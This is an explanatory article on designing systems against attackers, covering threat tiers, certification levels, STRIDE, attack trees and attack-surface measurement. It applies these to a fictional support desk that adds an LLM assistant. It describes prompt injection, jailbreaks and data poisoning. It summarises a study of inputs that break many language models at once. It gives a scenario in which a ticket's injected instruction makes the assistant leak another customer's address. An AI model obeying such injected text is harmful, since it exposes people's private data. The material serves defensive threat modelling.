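# Adversaries in systems engineering, and how AI components widen the attack surface

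## Why designing against attackers differs from designing against accidents

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing, building, running and retiring large technical systems, such as aircraft, power grids, hospital equipment and payment networks, so that their parts work together. Much of the work concerns failures caused by events such as worn parts, operator mistakes and lightning strikes. Engineers have long dealt with these events by estimating how often each one occurs and adding margins and backups until the chance of a disaster is small enough. This method does not suit attacks, because an attacker chooses which part fails and when. Systems security engineering is the branch of the discipline that deals with attacks. The problem has grown as engineers build AI into these systems, because attackers can manipulate a trained model in ways that ordinary software does not allow.

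### Terms for describing a system and what can go wrong with it

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), guideline SP 800-160 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not. The parts, or components, of a car include the steering motor and the software that controls it, but also data, procedures and people, such as the driver. An interface is any place where components meet and act on or communicate with each other, such as the steering wheel or the radio link that brings software updates. The life cycle runs from the first idea for the car to the scrapyard, including the factory and the repair shop, where an attacker may find easier access than on the road.

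An asset is anything of value that the system must protect, such as the passengers, the car, the record of where it has been, or its ability to drive. A loss occurs when someone takes an asset away or destroys it, or when it leaves the state its owner wants. Adversity is anything that can cause a loss, whether an attack, a driver's error, a worn bearing or a flood. Ross and colleagues define security as freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences, and they chose the wording to match a common definition of safety. A flat tyre is the same loss whether a nail or a knife caused it, so Ross and colleagues judge how bad a loss would be before they ask who or what might cause it.

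A trust boundary is a line in a system's design where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. In the car, one such boundary separates the entertainment unit, which accepts data from passengers' phones, from the steering controls. Ross and colleagues use the related idea of a security domain, a set of assets and resources under one set of rules. They want the system to check every request that enters a protected domain against the rules for who may do what.

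### Security as a property of the whole system

Suppose a building has a door lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds, and a fire alarm that anyone can set off from the street. Both meet their specifications, but together they let a burglar in. Security is in this sense an emergent property of the whole system, which nobody can find by examining the parts one at a time. Ross and colleagues reject even the cautious rule of thumb that a combination is as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. The combination may be less trustworthy than that part, so engineers have to assess it as a whole.

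In 2013 John Thomas, then president of the International Council on Systems Engineering, complained that systems engineers tended to hand safety and security requirements to specialists. He said the specialists then built safe parts, although the owner had wanted a safe system.

In October 1967 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on protecting classified information in computers that many people shared. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, edited by Willis Ware (1970) and usually called the Ware Report, described providing satisfactory controls as "in itself a system design problem". Software safeguards alone would not be enough, so hardware, communications, physical barriers, staff and office procedures also had to contribute. RAND (1970) published the original edition as a guide for the people who would design, program and operate the machines.

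### Design intent and user intent

A secure system has to satisfy both design intent, the behaviour the design is supposed to achieve, and user intent, the behaviour the user expects. Ross and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that goes out of control. If the steering function fails, the car has not met its design intent. If an attacker takes control away from the driver, the car has not met the user's intent, though the steering motor may be turning the wheels exactly as the attacker commands.

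An engineer who tested each part of the hijacked car against its specification might find nothing wrong. The specification lacks authorisation, a rule about who may give which command. An attacker often wants the system to do something normal, such as opening a door or moving money, that someone else is entitled to request. Reliability work does little to prevent this, because a steering motor that follows commands more reliably will also follow the hijacker's commands more reliably.

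### Why backups do not multiply under attack

The standard protection against accidents is redundancy, which means installing more than one of whatever must not fail. Suppose two independent units each fail once in 1,000 uses. The chance that both fail in the same use is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so adding a cheap second unit makes the system a thousand times less likely to fail.

The multiplication rests on an assumption. In general, the chance that units A and B both fail is

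P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and only if the failures are independent does the last term equal 1/1,000. If the backups are two copies with the same flaw, whatever sets off the flaw in one sets it off in the other. The last term is then close to 1, and the pair protects hardly better than a single unit. Even partial overlap is expensive. If a shared cause lies behind one in ten of each unit's failures, the pair fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times more often than the simple calculation promised.

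Engineers call this common mode failure, and it occurs even without an attacker. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using backups of different designs, perhaps from different makers. But an attacker undermines the calculation more than a shared defect does. The one-in-1,000 figure is the failure rate in ordinary use. A flaw triggered by only one input in a billion would barely affect that rate and would probably go unnoticed in testing, but an attacker who finds the input can send it as often as needed.

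Using backups with different flaws does not make it valid to multiply their failure probabilities when the threat is an attacker. The attacker must find both flaws, which takes more work, but can then exploit them in the same minute, a coincidence that would almost never happen by chance. The second backup is still valuable for the extra work it imposes, which depends on how capable the attacker is. Ross and colleagues add that diversity makes a design more complex and its behaviour harder to be sure of, and that it can cost more than it is worth.

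Ross and colleagues advise designers to ask first what can happen, leaving aside how likely it is. A long record of trouble-free use is good evidence about wear and tear but weak evidence about an attacker who has not yet tried. No amount of observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure, though it can reveal that one is insecure. Because the list of things that can happen has no natural end and budgets are limited, Ross and colleagues settle for a system that is "as secure as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance.

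### Components that learn

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A bank's payment program might hold any transfer above $10,000 until a second person signs off. An auditor can read that rule in the code, and a tester can try amounts on either side of the limit.

A trained model usually has no line of code that a developer can correct to remove an unwanted behaviour. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, models of the kind now in wide use pass their input through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, developers run examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The largest models train on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In a second stage, called post-training,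 developers refine the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. What the model has learned is spread across its weights as patterns that nobody wrote down. To change a behaviour, a developer must therefore usually train the model further or put other software around it.

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its input is the prompt, which can hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched. The model is usually only part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other applications. An agent is an AI component that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a database. Ordinary software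 passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model as new input, and repeats until the task is done.

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, models are open to attacks that traditional software does not face because they learn statistically from data. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it, such as an image of a stop sign altered so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. All four enlarge the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can put something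 into a system or get something out.

The misread stop sign does not fit neatly into the distinction between design intent and user intent. The software computes what its weights determine, no part has broken, and nobody has seized the controls. Its designers intended it to recognise stop signs, but they expressed that intention through training examples and test scores rather than as a rule in the software. An attacker can search for inputs on which the learned behaviour departs from that intention.

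### Many copies of one model

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies respond in the same way to the same input, apart from any randomness the operator allows in the output. Ten copies that check each other's work are therefore closer to one checker than to ten.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes five fraud-detection agents with a common design. A new kind of fraud that looks legitimate to one may look legitimate to all five, and their confident agreement then looks like confirmation. It proposes giving all five the same transactions, including kinds of fraud absent from their training data, and measuring how similar their answers are. Agreement on a wrong answer reveals a shared blind spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software development, where one model may now write the code, defend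 it and test it. Those stages protect a product because they seldom fail in the same place at the same time, but a model that misses a weakness in one role tends to miss it in the others.

Buying models from several companies may be less of a safeguard than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how different the models are. In a study of AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. Whether this holds outside financial markets is an open question.

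Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect under attack by counting how many distinct inputs it took to break every language model in each pool they tested. A model was broken if it gave a harmful answer to a request it should refuse. Their program looked for one input that would defeat as many models as possible, set aside the models it defeated, and repeated the search on the rest. A low count means the models share weaknesses.

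They then trained the models further on text from a single stronger model, a common and cheap technique called distillation. In a pool of eight models from five developers, the average count fell from 5.4 attacks to 4.1 after training on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In a pool of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1, and then to 1.7 after more training on output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Testing one model at a time would not have revealed much of the change. In a third pool, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the models dropped by 15.0%, while the average resistance of the individual models dropped by only 5.3%.

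These counts are upper limits, since a better search might find inputs that defeat more models at once. However, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the models' internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. The exact numbers will not carry over to a given product, but an engineer who wants three models to back each other up can use the same method, attacking all three together and counting how many different inputs it takes to defeat them.

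## Who attacks, and how strong an attacker a design must withstand

"The system shall resist attack" is a poor requirement because nobody can test it. With enough time, money and inside help, an attacker can defeat almost any system. Engineers therefore describe who might attack, choose how strong an attacker the design must stop, and leave stronger attackers to other protections, such as armed forces or the threat of retaliation. A threat actor is a person, group or state that may deliberately attack or misuse a system. Its capability is what it can do, its intent is what it wants, and its access is what it can already reach.

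### Listing the possible attackers

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) includes accidents as well as attacks in its list of threat sources. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment, software and power or cooling systems that fail through age or overload. Environmental sources include floods and regional power cuts. NIST also classes bombing as environmental, perhaps because bombs and earthquakes call for similar precautions in a computer room.

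The adversarial entries are specific, and some are awkward to consider. Organisations include competitors, suppliers, partners and customers, so a hospital that works through the list has to consider the company that maintains its scanners as a possible attacker. Individuals include outsiders and several kinds of insider, up to the privileged insider, such as an administrator who can change anything.

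NIST rates adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, each in five steps from very low to very high. Capability ranges from attackers who barely have the means for one successful attack to those who can keep up many coordinated attacks. Targeting ranges from attackers who may have no particular victim in mind to those who study one organisation's key employees and suppliers. NIST rates accidents and natural events only on their range of effects, meaning how much of the organisation's computing they would reach.

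The intent scale combines the attacker's goal and the wish to stay hidden in one rating. An attacker who disrupts computers and does not care who notices rates low or very low, while one who quietly keeps a presence in the network, ready to undermine a critical function later, rates high. A gang that locks a water company's computers and openly demands a ransom might therefore score low on intent, although it could do great harm.

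NIST allows an organisation to drop an attack from its analysis if it has identified no adversary capable of carrying it out. Each remaining attack needs some response, so the description of attackers starts to set requirements for the design. Wrongly dropping an attack is a serious mistake, because analysts give it no further attention. The ratings behind the decision are rough. On the 100-point version of NIST's rating scales, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, and NIST warns that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the assessor's judgement.

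### Six tiers of capability

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, ranks attackers in six tiers, mainly by skill and resources, in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Attackers in the lowest two tiers use known vulnerabilities (weaknesses through which an attack succeeds), those in the middle two discover new ones, and those in the top two create vulnerabilities in products that would otherwise be well protected.

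| Tier | Typical attacker | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Amateurs | Run attack code that other people wrote |
| II | More experienced individuals | Write their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities |
| III | Skilled criminals | Find and use unknown vulnerabilities, often to steal data and sell it |
| IV | Criminal or state teams | Discover vulnerabilities and build attacks in organised, well-funded groups |
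| V | States | Plant vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | States | Combine cyber attacks with spies and military force, in many operations at once |

A Soviet operation illustrates the top of the table. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen doctored IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet technicians had replaced a metal bar inside each machine with one that looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The United States learned of the operation only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers worked six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification, and the effort took several months.

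The Defense Science Board matched each pair of tiers to a different response. Ordinary defences can stop attackers in Tiers I and II if organisations carry them out properly. Against Tiers III and IV, owners have to limit the damage from successful attacks as well as repair known vulnerabilities. The board thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible and relied partly on deterrence. It proposed protecting only a small part of the armed forces to the highest standard, for example 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, because the country could not afford to protect everything this way. RAND later drew up comparable classes of attacker for the theft of AI models.

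The board's own evidence suggests that even the lowest standard was hard to meet. In military exercises, the Defense Department's test teams always broke into its networks with Tier I and II methods. A real attacker who uses such methods may be far more capable than the methods suggest. States usually try the simplest method that will work, which saves their best techniques and lets them blend in with common criminals. A company whose records show only crude phishing emails, which trick people into opening malicious files or links, therefore cannot rule out that a state is interested in it.

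Security engineers call the most determined of these attackers an advanced persistent threat, or APT. An APT has great skill and ample resources, pursues its target over a long period, and adapts when the defenders respond. It usually tries to gain a foothold in the victim's systems, from which it can steal information or prepare later sabotage. The term often refers to states, but it describes a way of operating as well as a level of skill, so a Tier IV team that breaks in, takes what it wants and leaves is not an APT.

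A defense that holds for a month may be good enough against an attacker who will give up after a night, but an advanced persistent threat (APT) may still be there when the month is over. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021) therefore includes the APT in the environment that engineers should design for. It calls for systems that can withstand an attack, recover from it and adapt, as well as keep attackers out.

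### Choosing the attacker that a design must stop

Nuclear security uses a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat. It plays the same role as the flood or earthquake that a civil engineer designs for. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rule describes well-trained, armed attackers who may split into several teams, bring a vehicle bomb and have help from an insider. Since 2007 the rule has also included cyber attack. Regular exercises with mock attackers test plant guards against the threat the rule describes.

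The commission keeps the details of the threat, such as the number of attackers, out of the public rule. Attackers who knew that the guards had prepared for ten intruders could send eleven, whereas a river does not respond to the published height of a flood wall. A separate US rule sets an upper limit on the threat by relieving plant operators of any duty to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Defence against a hostile state remains the government's job.

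Factories, power stations and waterworks have a more graduated scheme in IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the computers that control industrial equipment. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020) sets out its four security levels, which depend on the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation:

| Security level | What the system should withstand |
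|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means, with extended resources, skills specific to industrial control and high motivation |

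Each level adds technical requirements, which turn the description of an attacker into terms that a purchase contract can include. For logging in, level 1 requires the control system to identify and authenticate the people who use it. Level 2 requires a separate identity for each person. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, for anyone who connects over an untrusted network, and level 4 extends this to every network. An inspector can check each requirement without knowing who will attack.

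A plant does not need the same level everywhere. Its owner divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and sets a target level for each. The supplier states a product's capability level, which is the level it can provide when properly installed and configured. The achieved level is what the finished installation provides. If a waterworks sets a target of 3 for its pump controls but buys controllers capable of level 2, it has to make up the difference another way, perhaps with a firewall in front of them. Careless configuration could still leave the achieved level at 1.

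Level 1 is an especially doubtful choice because, by definition, certification to it gives no assurance against a deliberate attacker, even a poorly equipped one. Yet suppliers design and certify many industrial systems only to that level, according to ISASecure's *Learn How to Protect Your Systems with ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2*. ISA's *Commercial Off-the-Shelf Components Need Elevated Cybersecurity Protection* (2024) proposes making level 2 the minimum for off-the-shelf products. ISA, the International Society of Automation, runs the ISASecure certification programme and so has an interest in more certification, but the weakness of level 1 is clear from its definition.

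### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Words such as "moderate" and "sophisticated" leave room for argument. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators instead give points to the attack itself. The total is the attack potential, a measure of the effort and resources that an attacker would need. It has five factors:

- Time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. It scores from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months.
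- Expertise scores 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person who is familiar with the security of such products, 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the target scores 0 if public information is enough and 11 if the attacker needs secrets that only a few people hold.
- Window of opportunity reflects how much access the attack needs. It scores 0 if access is unlimited or unnecessary and 10 if the attacker needs at least a month of access or 100 samples of the product.
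- Equipment scores 0 if it is readily available and up to 9 if the attack needs several kinds of custom-made equipment.

In one case, an attack on a network device takes an expert two months. The expert needs only public documents, an ordinary computer and access to the device, which is reachable over the internet at any time. In a second, hypothetical case, someone releases a tool that does the hardest part, and a proficient person can then complete the same attack in a week.

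| Factor | Expert, two months | Proficient person, one week (illustration) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **4** |

Totals up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above that as Beyond High. The tool has therefore moved the attack from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability assessment, and at the second level a product has to resist attackers with Basic potential. A product vulnerable to the attack can still pass at that level if the attack takes two months, because it then requires more than Basic potential, but the same product fails if the attack takes one week.

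Most of the difference comes from time. If the attack still took two months but needed only a proficient person, it would score 10 and stay in the Enhanced-Basic band. If it still needed an expert but took only a week, it would score 7 and drop to Basic. A tool that speeds up experts can therefore invalidate a security claim even if it doesn't help beginners.

A designer can also use these factors to find defenses. Suppose an attacker needs two weeks to recover a secret key, and the system changes the key every week. The attack then fails, however skilled the attacker, because the window of opportunity is too short. But a method that recovered the key in three days would defeat this protection.

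The points are conventions, which the scheme's guidance describes as "not mathematically proven". Evaluators may adjust them for particular technologies or choose values between the steps. A score of 12 does not mean that an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 6, and the score does not measure how likely anyone is to try it. Under the guidance, engineers consider an attacker's motivation when choosing a level of protection, but the guidance notes that motivation is a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack, except at the extremes.

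A certificate can also leave its readers unaware of harder attacks. Guidance from Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, says that an assessment at the second level would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators only have to report remaining weaknesses in the next band up, Enhanced-Basic. A buyer worried about a well-funded criminal team would learn little from such a certificate.

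### Where levels and tiers break down

Although these scales are arbitrary, they let people check claims about a product's security. A buyer can specify a level, a laboratory can test for it, and two evaluators who score a product differently can find the factor they disagree on. If the requirement were just "resist attack", they could only compare opinions about whether the product seemed secure.

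The scales go out of date, however. ISASecure notes that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation, which define the IEC 62443 levels, have all increased significantly. Attacks that once took a specialist can come to count as "simple means" under an unchanged definition of level 2. Unless the standards writers also revise the technical requirements, a product can keep its level but lose much of its protection. The series has a five-year update cycle, but the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's list of publication dates shows that in 2020 the part containing the system requirements still dated from 2013.

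Common Criteria makes some allowance for this. Evaluators assessing a product built from certified components can normally skip weaknesses that were public before the components were evaluated. They must reconsider a weakness if it becomes apparent that new technology has made it much easier to exploit. This helps when there is a new evaluation, but a device already in use in a factory may not get one.

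Capability also passes from strong attackers to weak ones. The Defense Science Board noted that states may use criminal groups or other outsiders as proxies and give them better methods. Amateurs can reuse sophisticated tools once others have exposed them, and attack kits sold for between $40 and $4,000 in 2013. AI may speed up this spread by doing work that once needed an expert. A requirement to stop "Tier II attackers" can therefore suddenly become harder to meet. Scoring individual attacks handles this better than sorting attackers into tiers, provided that someone recalculates the scores when a freely available tool reduces the expertise and time an attack needs.

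Insiders are the hardest attackers to place on these scales. For example, a dismissed waterworks control engineer whose password still works has skills specific to industrial control, as at IEC level 3, needs only the simple means of level 2, and may have the high motivation of level 4. In the Defense Science Board's ranking, spies whom a state recruits through bribery or blackmail belong to Tier VI, but an angry employee acting alone has no obvious place. NIST lists insiders but has no separate scale for access, which affects its ratings mainly through the "opportunities" that form part of capability.

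The same problem can distort an attack-potential score. Suppose a layman could carry out an attack in a month with ordinary equipment, given sensitive design information and moderate access to the product. The attack scores 4 for time, 7 for knowledge and 4 for window of opportunity, and the total of 15 puts it in the Moderate band. An employee on the design team may already have the information and the access. Only the 4 points for time would then remain, so an ordinary employee could carry out an attack that the score places well beyond a Basic attacker.

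The design basis threat handles insiders better than tiers or scores do because it describes particular attackers without having to rank them on a single scale. The US nuclear rule treats an insider as a separate threat and also covers one who helps an armed group from outside. An engineer using tiers or scores can do the same by writing a separate case for each role with special access, such as the administrator or the maintenance contractor, and asking what that person could do without unusual skill.

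## Mapping and measuring the attack surface before and after an AI component is added

After engineers decide which attackers a system must withstand, they look for ways those attackers could get in. They record their findings in a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, from whom, and how attackers could reach it.

An invented company runs a support desk. Customers type requests, called tickets, into a form on the company's website and read the answers on the same site. Support workers read the tickets in a staff console, where they can also look up any customer's address and orders. The company's engineers map the desk before adding an AI assistant.

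### Drawing the system and questioning each part

A data flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the version Microsoft's engineers draw. Rectangles stand for interactors, which are the people and outside systems at the edges. Circles stand for processes, which are running programs. Pairs of parallel lines stand for data stores, and arrows show the data flows between these elements. The engineers then add trust boundaries as dotted lines. Microsoft's *threat modeling once again* gives a rule for placing them: a boundary always separates elements that run at different privilege levels.

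The support desk has two interactors (the customer and the support worker), two processes (the website and the staff console) and two data stores (the tickets and the customer database). Five two-way connections join them, which makes ten arrows. One trust boundary separates customers from the website. Another separates the website, which can reach only the tickets, from the console, which can also reach the customer database.

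First drafts of such diagrams often leave something out. Hernan and colleagues describe a sales system whose first diagram showed data going into a database but nobody reading it. The customer had not asked for a way to read the data, but somebody would eventually read it, and for security the design had to specify who. They also advise drawing everything beyond a trust boundary as a plain interactor, because an attacker can bypass the company's web form and send the website anything.

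The engineers then ask what could go wrong at each element. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo for Microsoft's product teams, sorts threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Threat | What it undermines | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider logs in with a support worker's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a ticket after the customer has sent it |
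| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | A worker denies looking up a neighbour's address, and no log shows otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One customer reads another's tickets |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the form until the ticket store is full |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer gains a support worker's permissions |

In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, all six questions apply to processes. Only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. This gives 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 52 questions for the support desk. Many have quick answers, and the flows that cross a trust boundary deserve most of the analyst's time. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) notes that evaluators have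 praised STRIDE as lightweight but found that it scales poorly to complex systems.

Even a full set of answers covers only the individual parts of the system. Hernan and colleagues warn that new threats often appear when joining two systems breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

### Finding the attacker's easiest route

STRIDE produces a list of threats, but an attacker may need several steps to carry out any of them and may have several ways to take each step. An attack tree, as described in Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), shows these steps and alternatives by putting the attacker's goal at the top and breaking it down into smaller goals. The attacker needs to complete only one branch under an OR node, but every branch under an AND node.

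In Schneier's example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can cut it open, bribe the owner for the combination, or eavesdrop on the owner. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. The costs and skill ratings below are invented.

| Step | Cost | Skill needed (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cut the safe open | $10,000 | 3 |
| Bribe the owner | $20,000 | 1 |
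| Eavesdrop: plant a microphone | $2,000 | 4 |
| Eavesdrop: get the owner to say the combination | $5,000 | 2 |

The burglar pays for both eavesdropping steps, so their costs add up to $7,000. Someone able to do the harder step can also do the easier one, so eavesdropping needs skill 4, the higher of the two ratings. At the OR node above, the burglar picks the easiest branch. The lowest cost is $7,000 and the lowest skill is 1.

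The $7,000 attack needs skill 4, and the attack that needs only skill 1 costs $20,000, so no burglar can have both the lower cost and the lower skill requirement. A designer worried about unskilled burglars should first remove the branches that need more skill from the tree, and then look for the cheapest attack that remains. Schneier recommends combining a tree with knowledge of the attacker in this way.

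An attack tree also shows how much a defence achieves. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the person who knows the combination a better salary might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost only $60,000, because the burglar could hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk worked out which quantities an analyst can safely calculate from the bottom of a tree upwards. The cost of an attack and the skill it requires both qualify. The cost of defence does not, because the result can change when the same attacks are drawn as a different tree. Suppose an attack needs step A and then either B or C, and blocking these steps costs $5, $3 and $4. Blocking A stops every attack for $5. But if the analyst draws the same attacks as two separate branches, "A and B"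 and "A and C", and adds up the lowest cost of blocking each, the total is $3 + $4 = $7.

The main weakness of an attack tree is that it contains only the attacks somebody thought of. Still, drawing one can help people see that they are worrying about the wrong attack. Schneier drew a tree of the ways to read email encrypted with the program PGP, whose users worried about the length of their keys. Recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking even the shorter keys.

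### Measuring the ways in

An attack tree starts from one goal, but engineers also want to know whether a new version of a system is more exposed overall than the last one. They often call this exposure the system's attack surface, but they use the term loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition.

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, measured the attack surface of Windows by counting features that attackers tend to use. They listed 20 such features and gave each a weight. An open network socket scored 1.0. A background service scored 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. Following Microsoft's security checklist lowered the score of Windows NT 4.0 with its web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to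 305.1. The Code Red worm, which spread through Microsoft's web server, did not affect machines set up according to the checklist.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Manadhata and Wing (2011) point out in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, the Windows team chose its features from the history of attacks on Windows and set its weights by expert intuition. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on Linux, they found no systematic way to set the weights, so they had to treat every feature alike.

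They replaced the list of features with three kinds of resource that an attacker can use in any software. Methods are the routines that take data in or send it out. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets. Data items are stored things, such as files, that an attacker can write and the system later reads, or the reverse. Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A routine with administrator rights has a high damage potential, and one that only logged-in staff can run takes more effort to reach. With d for damage potential and e for effort, the measure is a set of three totals:

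attack surface = (sum of d/e over methods, sum of d/e over channels, sum of d/e over data items).

Manadhata and Wing report separate totals instead of adding them into one score. Howard and colleagues had already warned against reading much into a single sum, since a system with many open sockets and no weak accounts could score the same as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets. They also warned against comparing unlike systems, such as Windows and Linux.

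### The support desk before and after

For the support desk, damage potential is 1 for misleading text, 3 for access to tickets or to a single customer's record, and 9 for access to every customer's record. Effort is 1 if any customer can use the resource and 9 if using it requires a staff login. These numbers are invented and are useful only for comparison.

The company now adds an assistant, a language model running on the company's own server. It reads each new ticket, queries the customer database, and writes a reply that the customer sees on the website.

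| Resource | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Website accepts a ticket | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Website shows the reply | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Staff console shows tickets and looks up customers | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 | 1 |
| Assistant reads a ticket and queries the database | none | 9 ÷ 1 = 9 |
| **Methods** | **7** | **16** |
| Public web connection | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Staff network connection | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 | 1 |
| **Channels** | **4** | **4** |
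| Stored ticket text | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 9 ÷ 1 = 9 |
| **Data items** | **1** | **9** |

The number of channels stays at 4, so a scan of the company's network connections would find nothing new. The increase comes from the tickets. Customers could always write anything in them, but the console only displayed the text to a worker, who might believe a lie but would be unlikely to obey an order to send out another customer's address. Now that the assistant reads the tickets, a customer can write a prompt injection that tells it to use its permissions to look up another customer and put that person's address in the reply.

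The staff console has the same access to customer records as the assistant, but it scores 1 and the assistant scores 9. This is because only workers with a login can use the console, while anyone can trigger the assistant by filing a ticket. If customers could edit fields in the customer database, such as delivery instructions, those fields would need their own row, because the assistant reads them too.

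Howard and colleagues described this pattern long before language models were in wide use. In a typical virus attack, a program arrives as data inside a carrier, such as an email, and software on the victim's machine interprets it as instructions. In their terms, the common advice to turn off macros (small programs inside documents) removes one interpreter. Adding the assistant introduces another, which can interpret ordinary prose as instructions.

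On the data flow diagram, the assistant adds one process and two connections, which add 18 STRIDE questions for a total of 70. Deciding where the trust boundary goes is harder. In *threat modeling once again*, Microsoft stresses that the arrows represent the movement of data, not code. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares 21 permission systems for agents, treats the two as a single "task flow" because to an agent, instructions are just another form of data. The company's standing instructions, the customer's ticket and the results of the database query all reach the model as one text, so part of the trust boundary lies inside the prompt.

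### What the score leaves out

These totals estimate how much harm an attacker could do, and how easily, if the system has a usable flaw. They are not probabilities of breach, which also depend on whether such a flaw exists and whether anyone looks for it. Manadhata and Wing note that a system can have a large attack surface but few vulnerabilities.

The assistant's effort score is open to judgment. The table gives it 1 because anyone can file a ticket, but an analyst could reasonably enter 3 because writing a ticket that the model obeys might take many attempts. The assistant and the ticket text would then score 3 each, and the three totals would be 10, 4 and 3. The totals would be the same if the effort stayed at 1 and the company instead restricted the assistant's queries to the customer who filed the ticket, which would lower damage potential from 9 to 3. The totals don't reflect how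 reliable each change is. The higher effort score depends on the model continuing to resist trickery, so a more persuasive ticket could undo it overnight, while the query restriction is a rule in ordinary software that applies whatever the model has read.

Adding up resources one at a time also hides how they combine. For an attacker to steal an address through the assistant, the assistant must follow an instruction that the attacker put in a ticket, it must have access to other people's records, and its reply must reach the attacker. The table shows only that two rows have high scores. An attack tree puts the three conditions under an AND node, which shows that the company can stop this attack by reliably removing any one of them.

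### Adapting threat modelling to AI

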